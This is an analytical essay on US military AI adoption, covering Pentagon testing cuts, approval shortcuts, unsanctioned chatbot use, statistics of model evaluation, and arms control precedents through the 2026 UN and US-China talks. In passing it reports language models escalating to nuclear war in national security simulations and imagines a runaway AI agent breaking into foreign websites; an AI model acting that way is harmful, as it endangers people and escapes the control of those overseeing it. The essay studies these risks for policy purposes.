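As of February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October review by the congressional auditors. The auditors questioned officials on ten projects, including some for recognizing targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

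Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The three uncertain answers are still worrying, because a force needs monitoring to find the faults its tests missed.

Organizational friction delayed the safety work along with the technology. The division responsible for these guidelines should have been using the time, but Military Times reports that it had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February and didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganization. Congress had also authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to oversee it. In August, Kane and Chaudhry found that none of the three existed, although all the deadlines had passed.

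Even long testing can miss a critical fault. In 2003, after decades of testing, American Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that crews using the Patriot's mostly automatic mode had learned to trust the system unconditionally, and that an official task force later found they had no way to question it when its assumptions failed. A trial that measures how well a radar identifies aircraft won't necessarily show how a tired crew behaves after the system has been right for weeks.

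### Cuts, waivers and faster approvals

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the director of operational test and evaluation and gave it seven days to comply. In the order, he justified the cuts as removing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. By one count, the office lost nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget. Kane and Chaudhry put the staff cut at roughly half, and the larger figure may include contractors.

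The military services kept their own test organizations, so trials continued. The cuts mainly reduced the number of people outside the services who could challenge a test plan or an optimistic result. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models. Steckler warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. Nobody has yet shown that the cuts caused a particular weapon to fail, but weaker oversight makes such a failure harder to trace.

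The plans for autonomous weapons raise a similar concern about the independence of testing. Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on September 30, a Pentagon office would prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single joint task force as the organization to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A commander who has promised to deploy a weapon by a certain date is badly placed to judge whether it has failed its trials, even though the task force's officers would know the weapons well and have to deal with their faults.

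Hegseth's January strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements in testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board can't cancel the operational tests required by law for major programs. Much of the rest of the process is department policy, including Directive 3000.09, although nobody has said publicly whether the board could waive that directive. Kane and Chaudhry describe the board's powers but don't name any waivers, so there's no public basis for saying that it has weakened the testing of any system. Congress could protect more rules from waiver by writing them into law. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

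The department's approach to counter-drone weapons shows in more detail how it shortens reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo meant to speed up their approval. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, appears to be the department's own announcement. Under the memo, officials should reuse relevant test data, and lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

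Most of this would save time without losing information. But an official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force, while the announcement mentions no such duty for an official who approves one. An official with a weak but real doubt may therefore find it easier to approve. The rule on repeat reviews would also work badly for language models, because a new version can behave differently in ways its developer hasn't listed.

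Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race tends to lower safety standards. They contrast today's AI debate with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Although the United States was in an arms race at the time, he still thought the public's view of acceptable risk should shape the limit.

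By their argument, someone with authority must decide how many errors are acceptable, and extra time can't replace that decision. Without it, testers can spend a year establishing that a model misidentifies 3 percent of vehicles and still be unable to say whether it passes. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Kane and Chaudhry, by contrast, want independent testers to compare target recognition with human analysts. That comparison can show whether software improves on current practice, but it can also hide a serious danger, because a model's fault recurs at every headquarters that runs it, while an analyst's bad habit affects only that analyst's work.

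The Pentagon does not always put speed first. A rule that took effect in September requires AI-written code to go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These records should help investigators trace a fault that appears in several systems.

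### Tools used without approval

Some staff have used AI tools before anyone approved them. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon employees had used the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot on work computers for days before the department blocked it. The Space Force had tried to keep official work off public AI services with its temporary ban in 2023.

The department has also offered approved substitutes such as GenAI.mil, and the Army's secure workspaces for building software let the Army supervise local improvisation. The bans remain in place. MeriTalk reports that the September rule prohibits software developers from putting non-public department information into generative AI tools unless the tools are approved and run on department systems.

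The DeepSeek case shows that unsanctioned use has happened, but how common it is remains unclear. A ban doesn't show that many people were breaking it, and GenAI.mil's popularity doesn't show how many of its users had previously used unsanctioned tools.

Even a little unsanctioned use harms safety evaluation, because anyone who reports a strange answer from a forbidden tool also admits to breaking the rules. The department can at least collect complaints about an approved tool. A slow review therefore does hidden harm if the wait drives people to forbidden tools. But approval for office use mainly protects data, and staff may mistake it for a guarantee of accurate answers.

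### The captain who waited

The clearest example of how testing can help people who want faster adoption is the warship captain in Steckler's account, who put off an AI-based update because he didn't trust it. The update was already available, so a faster contract or approval wouldn't have changed his decision. He might have installed it sooner if he'd had results from a similar ship against similar missiles, a list of known failures, or a tested way to return to the old version.

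An invented calculation shows why. Suppose the captain thinks the update has a 90 percent chance of working, which would raise his chance of stopping a missile by 2 percentage points, and a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden fault, which would lower it by 30 points. On average, the update would lower his chance of stopping a missile by 1.2 points, so he should wait. If thorough tests of the same software find no fault and reduce his estimate of that risk to 2 percent, the update would raise his chance by about 1.4 points on average, and he should install it.

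Plenty of military AI has spread without such evidence, though. Maven's users doubled in 2026, although its latest public accuracy figures were two years old. Users may demand less evidence when someone else suffers from their mistakes. A captain whose missile defense fails can lose his ship within a minute, whereas a planner who accepts a wrong target may never learn of the error. Users' caution is therefore a poor substitute for formal testing of systems whose errors harm other people, and these systems may spread fastest without such testing.

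Vendors can't easily supply the missing evidence, because they have an interest in the result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) recommends that the Defense Department build its own technical team to check companies' claims and introduce systems in phases. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress pay universities and federally funded research centers to run independent tests.

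### Testing a model before its replacement arrives

Frontier developers release new versions every few months, while Kane and Chaudhry estimate that a single security authorization takes 12 to 18 months. If a new version came out every three months, a model would be four to six versions behind by the time it was authorized. Tests of what a model can do have no standard length, but simple statistics give a lower limit.

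Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that a model makes fewer than one serious error in 100 cases. They need about 300 independent trials without an error, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would pass that many only about 5 percent of the time. To show fewer than one error in 1,000, they need about 3,000. If a range can run ten live trials a day, the first test takes a month and the second takes ten months. A developer that replaces the model every three months would replace it three times before the second test ended.

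Software can run through 3,000 stored images in minutes. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models therefore leaves time for a large test on images that analysts have already labeled, but little time for live trials against people trying to fool the system. The Pentagon says its testers are developing methods that rely more on simulation. Simulations can cover many more cases than live trials, but they include only the kinds of deception that someone thought to program.

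Tests of judgment are slower still. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* proposes treating models like junior staff officers and judging how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. This would be far more informative than a quiz, but experienced officers would have to set the problems and grade the answers. A good record for one version is also only partial evidence about the next.

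A result may not even hold for the same model if someone changes its instructions. Several studies found that unmodified language models escalated unpredictably in national security scenarios, often to nuclear war. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports its own study, in which telling a model to be cautious or consider de-escalation significantly reduced this. The article treats the finding as a reason for less alarm. The finding also means that a safety test applies only to a model together with its instructions, and that a local user could undo the improvement by editing a sentence. No test office could examine all 103,000 agents that Pentagon staff built in five weeks.

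The department could set each tool's update schedule according to its use. It could update a tool that drafts routine reports after quick automated checks, but keep a tool that ranks targets on one tested version until a replacement had passed the same live trials. Commanders would then sometimes work with an older model than their staff use for memos, which is awkward but probably safer. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs constant updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

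### Which delays are worth keeping

Most steps in the process combine useful work with waiting.

| Step | What it can reveal | What only costs time |
|---|---|---|
| Operational trials | Failures in bad weather, under jamming or against decoys | Waiting for a range or for staff |
| Security authorization | Ways the software could expose a network | The queue, or a full repeat of another office's review |
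| Legal review | Uses of the weapon that would break the law | Files waiting for a lawyer |
| Limited use with monitoring | Errors the tests missed, and how users respond to them | Use without records or anyone to read them |
| Budgets and contracts | Very little about safety | Nearly all of it, unless testers have access meanwhile |

Waiting can occasionally help even when nobody in the military is testing a model, because millions of civilian customers may find its faults while an army negotiates a contract. But those customers won't find out how the model responds to decoy tanks or forged radio messages, and the developer may have replaced the version they used by the time the contract is ready.

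Kane and Chaudhry recommend giving frequently updated models provisional security approval and then monitoring them, while still independently testing whether they do what the vendor claims. This is sensible because it shortens the security review but keeps the delay for testing. Under their plan, a model could clear its security review in weeks but could not be used for targeting until someone had compared its accuracy with that of human analysts.

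## Whether slow adoption leaves time for arms control

The years it takes to field a weapon give diplomats, as well as testers, time to work. Preemptive arms control means agreeing on limits before a weapon is mature or widely fielded. Few people have a stake in keeping the weapon at that stage, because factories and officers' careers don't yet depend on it. By contrast, the Pentagon had been developing multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) for about five years by the time Congress held hearings on them.

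When negotiations start early, nobody yet knows what the weapon will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control while its harms are hard to foresee, and that by the time they are obvious, it is hard to change. Early negotiators also struggle to define what they want to ban. A ban drafted in 2014 on machines that fire without a human command could have covered the automatic guns that warships had used against incoming missiles since the 1980s, but missed a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

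Slow adoption should give negotiators more time, but only if something alarms governments before a weapon's first shocking use. Suppose a treaty takes four years to negotiate once governments take the danger seriously, and they do so only after that first use, two years before most armies have the weapon. Negotiators run out of time. If friction delays everything by five years, the first use also comes five years later, and negotiators still have only two years. The war in Ukraine could alarm governments sooner, though it also makes other countries' generals want the drones used there.

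Slow adoption can also make the danger look remote, so that governments don't use the extra time for arms control. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

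### Four early bans

States have occasionally agreed to ban a weapon before armies relied on it, with mixed results.

| Agreement | Maturity of the weapon | Military value at the time | Means of verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons | Balloons could carry bombs but not aim them | Low, but likely to rise | None | Expired in 1905; several great powers rejected its renewal |
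| 1967 Outer Space Treaty, on nuclear weapons in orbit | Feasible, but neither superpower had stationed any | Low compared with missiles on land and in submarines | Each state's own tracking of satellites | No confirmed breach |
| 1971 Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor | Mostly studies | Low compared with submarines | A right to observe without interfering | No confirmed breach |
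| 1995 protocol on blinding lasers | Prototypes, and at least one product for sale | Modest | None | No army has openly made them a regular weapon |

The 1899 Hague declaration against bombing from balloons is the closest thing to a test of whether slow adoption gives arms control enough time. William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years. He argued that existing balloons would scatter bombs on soldiers and civilians alike, but that later aircraft might strike accurately at the decisive point and shorten a battle. Uncertainty about the technology therefore counted against a permanent ban. The five years ended before anyone had a useful bomber. Governments renewed the declaration in 1907, but France, Germany, Russia and Italy stayed out, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. Diplomats had twelve years between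 the first agreement and the first bombs from an airplane, but the ban failed because aircraft had become worth having.

The Outer Space Treaty allowed most of what the superpowers wanted to do in space. They could keep spy satellites, and their missiles could pass through space on the way to a target. The Soviet Union tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, and the US government decided that this didn't break the treaty. The Seabed Treaty likewise doesn't cover submarines, which can hide and move, unlike launchers fixed to the ocean floor.

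The laser protocol is the most relevant to AI, because lasers were already common in 1995 and armies did not intend to give them up. The protocol prohibits only laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, dazzle a driver or damage a sensor. The Pentagon canceled a portable laser weapon the same month states adopted the protocol, and a Chinese company had been advertising one earlier that year, so the ban came very late in the time available for arms control but still held.

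### What the lasting bans gave up

States gave up little under the three bans that lasted, because their armed forces had legal substitutes that worked as well or better, such as submarines instead of seabed launchers. These bans also had no expiry date, so a state that changed its mind would have to break or leave an agreement instead of letting it lapse. Verification doesn't explain why they lasted and others didn't, since the laser protocol has none. A state that cheated on that protocol would gain a weapon of modest use and damage its reputation.

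This finding has an obvious weakness, because people can judge a weapon's value more easily after they have developed it. If no one spends money on seabed missiles for fifty years, they will look useless even if development could have made them useful. A weapon can also regain its value. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Satellites matter far more to armies now than in 1967, so a bomb in orbit might be worth more to a state that wanted to disable its opponent's satellites. Four agreements are also too few to establish a rule.

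Landmines provide similar evidence. Armies already used them widely when a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Most of the world's states joined the treaty, although the United States, Russia and China didn't. By February 2026, five European neighbors of Russia had left it because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion.

If AI follows this pattern, governments could probably agree to keep AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, since few leaders want to hand over that decision. Limits on terminal guidance would be much harder to agree on, because terminal guidance reportedly makes drones far more likely to hit their targets. Slow adoption gives diplomats more time to negotiate both limits, but militaries would still give up just as much by limiting terminal guidance.

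### Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone

Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI's properties will make most treaties fail, however much time diplomats have. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls in this zone when outsiders can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones and both sectors have built it into much of what they do.

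If a civilian system looks the same as a military one, a state can hide a weapons program inside ordinary business, so inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals a great deal besides the weapon. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning how the country's tanks and ships fight, but an inspector checking how an army used a language model might need to see the training data, the software and the plans that the model helps to write. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for general models.

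Vaynman and Volpe's earlier research compared the main weapon technologies of the past 150 years. Warships and military aircraft have usually been easy to distinguish from civilian ships and aircraft, but AI may change that. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary freighter. Vaynman and Volpe also think AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours. Given organizational friction, hours is probably too short for anything troops have to learn to use, though it may be right for software that a small cyber unit runs.

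Slow military adoption addresses only half of the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. It delays the spread of AI through armed forces, but companies and households keep adopting it, and civilian use is what lets a state hide a military program. Vaynman and Volpe think the time left to set new rules is probably shrinking as both sectors integrate AI more deeply.

The argument is stronger against limits on owning or training models than against limits on what armies do with them. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, has proposed that each autonomous weapon keep a sealed record of its attacks, including the operator's command, which investigators could later request if a strike looked suspicious. Inspecting a record would expose one attack instead of a whole network. But a state at war could refuse the request or claim that jamming had destroyed the record, and the method couldn't reveal a banned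 system that a state was holding back for the first day of a war.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states can limit AI itself, so they propose making its military versions easier to recognize. They point to the 1960s, when the Cold War superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Military planners then moved the missiles into hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart, though governments had made these choices for other reasons.

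A small group of leading states and companies would deliberately make similar choices for AI. Vaynman and Volpe call this group a cartel because its members would set rules for themselves and stricter ones for outsiders. The rules could include a cryptographic mark inside every military AI system, special chips, development on networks cut off from civilian ones, and software that lets people trace how it reached a decision. Members would audit one another and sell advanced military AI only to buyers who followed the rules. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters of nuclear technology coordinate their conditions of sale.

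Companies might join for money. Buyers pay more for certified timber, for example, and the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also pay for enforcement that companies couldn't manage alone, such as customs checks on the trade in certified diamonds.

However, while the cryptographic mark can prove that a declared system is military, its absence can't prove that a system is civilian. A government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. To catch that, the members would have to search unmarked systems, which would require the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe say states will refuse. Even audits of the marked systems could reveal more than an army wants a rival to know.

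The proposal also conflicts with the Pentagon's effort to adopt new commercial models quickly. Separate chips and development would make military AI slower and more expensive, so the cartel would have to add organizational friction deliberately. It would also have to overcome the mistrust between Washington and its suppliers, evident in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Vaynman and Volpe concede in a note that any cartel depends on cheating being unattractive. A cheater's advantage must be small and hard to keep secret for long, and the first state to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's prediction of a decisive lead will deny that these conditions hold. The cartel could work if a short lead in AI matters little, and a similar condition protected the ban on blinding lasers.

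### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The laser protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. The UN holds its main talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who switches one on may not know what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify if its pilot selects the targets and decides when to attack, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

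The UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade. Before the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

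On November 21, the delegates gave the expert group two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and urged states to act on an October UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

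Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a text to produce, but the governments that would have to give up the most have promised nothing. Encouragingly, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it depends on drones more than almost any other country. Ukraine may expect to keep the weapons it uses now, since a narrow ban might not cover weapons whose targets are still chosen by pilots in most cases.

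That distinction may not last. Cordula Droege of the Red Cross warned that if states leave AI in weapons unregulated, it will be much harder to bring under control later, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). She doesn't want to ban every autonomous weapon, but she most clearly opposes letting machines target human beings. Like the laser protocol, a ban on such targeting would prohibit one use of a technology without banning the technology itself.

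Timing is also a problem. The laser protocol took effect almost three years after states adopted it. If states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and it takes as long to come into effect, it will bind its first members in the second half of 2031. If developers released a new version of a model every three months, they would replace it about nineteen times between the 2026 conference and the protocol taking effect. Organizational friction would have to keep these weapons out of regular use for that whole period, and Ukraine's fast approvals make that doubtful.

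Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). Supporters of the landmine treaty took that route in the 1990s. It prevents a single country from vetoing an agreement but allows the largest military powers to stay away.

Those powers haven't consistently backed voluntary principles either. At the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on matters such as human responsibility and testing. The United States and China declined, although both had endorsed the statement from the first summit in 2023. Their refusal to endorse even a declaration with no legal force is a bad sign for any stronger agreement.

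### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's statement at the time covered only the decision to use the weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

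Its attitude changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming skill at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm about Mythos had prompted discussions of an emergency channel. This single case rests on officials' own account of their motives, but it suggests that a new model can create the urgency that slow military adoption takes away, even before any army fields it.

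Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next session was due in November, but it isn't clear whether it took place separately from that month's summit.

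Confidence-building measures reduce misunderstanding without limiting what a state may own. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommended crisis hotlines and incident sharing for general models, partly because the UN talks cover only weapons and therefore exclude most generative AI. Such measures are quicker to agree on than treaties and easier to revise as models change, but they are also easier to abandon.

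The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into another country's websites could trigger a notification. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notification. A prompt call could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But a state that had attacked on purpose could also call and claim it was an accident, so the channel would help only if technical staff on both sides could check that claim.

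By the American account, the leaders went further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions," which is a much narrower promise. The Chinese state news agency's account is vaguer. It quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

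On the narrow reading, a general could order a bombing campaign, which is a major action with a human involved, and let software choose every target. Neither side has therefore given up anything it is known to want, and the promise may last for that reason, as the Seabed Treaty has. It could still be a useful start if the dialogue produced a written list of decisions that people must make.

Suspicion will make arms control difficult. Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in foreign data centers. Washington may have good reasons for that policy, but a Chinese negotiator could easily conclude that American talk of shared risks serves the same purpose.

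### Fielding or release

The usual assumption that the window for arms control closes when troops receive the weapon suits a blinding laser, which an army has to design, buy and issue. It fits a general AI model less well, because such a model can take on a military task without anyone building a weapon. Within months of DeepSeek releasing R1, for example, a Chinese military unit was asking for a system based on one of the company's models. Anyone could download R1, and no later agreement could have recalled the copies.

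When the window closes therefore depends on what states want to limit.

| Possible limit | When it becomes much harder | Does slow military adoption help? |
|---|---|---|
| On releasing a very capable model | When the developer publishes it or a thief copies it | No |
| On AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | When a force builds its launch procedures around AI | Yes, considerably |
| On weapons that choose human targets | When units in combat rely on them | Yes, but less for armies at war |
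| On AI that recommends targets to officers | When headquarters reorganize around it | Less each year, as tools such as Maven spread |

Only developers or their governments can keep the first window open, by holding a model back, and delays in the Pentagon have no effect on it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to remain mostly commercial and public. If they are right, this window will usually close before diplomats have met.

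The laser protocol suggests that the other windows can stay open after a model's release, since states banned one use of lasers when lasers were already in hospitals, factories and tanks. But a limit on use is easier to break with AI, because a small change can turn a permitted system into a prohibited one. To break the laser protocol, an army would have to manufacture a new weapon and give it to soldiers. A drone that already steers itself toward a target its pilot has chosen might need only a software update to choose the target as well, and an inspector who examined it the day before the update would have found nothing illegal.

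A state could thus obey a ban for years and still be ready to break it within days of a crisis. Its rival would know this and might prepare the same update. Rules on hardware would make the change slower and easier to notice. States could, for instance, require drones to have electronics that prevent them from firing without a link to a human operator. But Ukraine and Russia adopted terminal guidance largely because jamming cuts such links, so armies facing heavy jamming would have the strongest reasons to refuse. States could more easily start with weapons that don't face this problem, such as fixed guns guarding a border, because a cable can connect them to an operator and few armies would lose much by agreeing.
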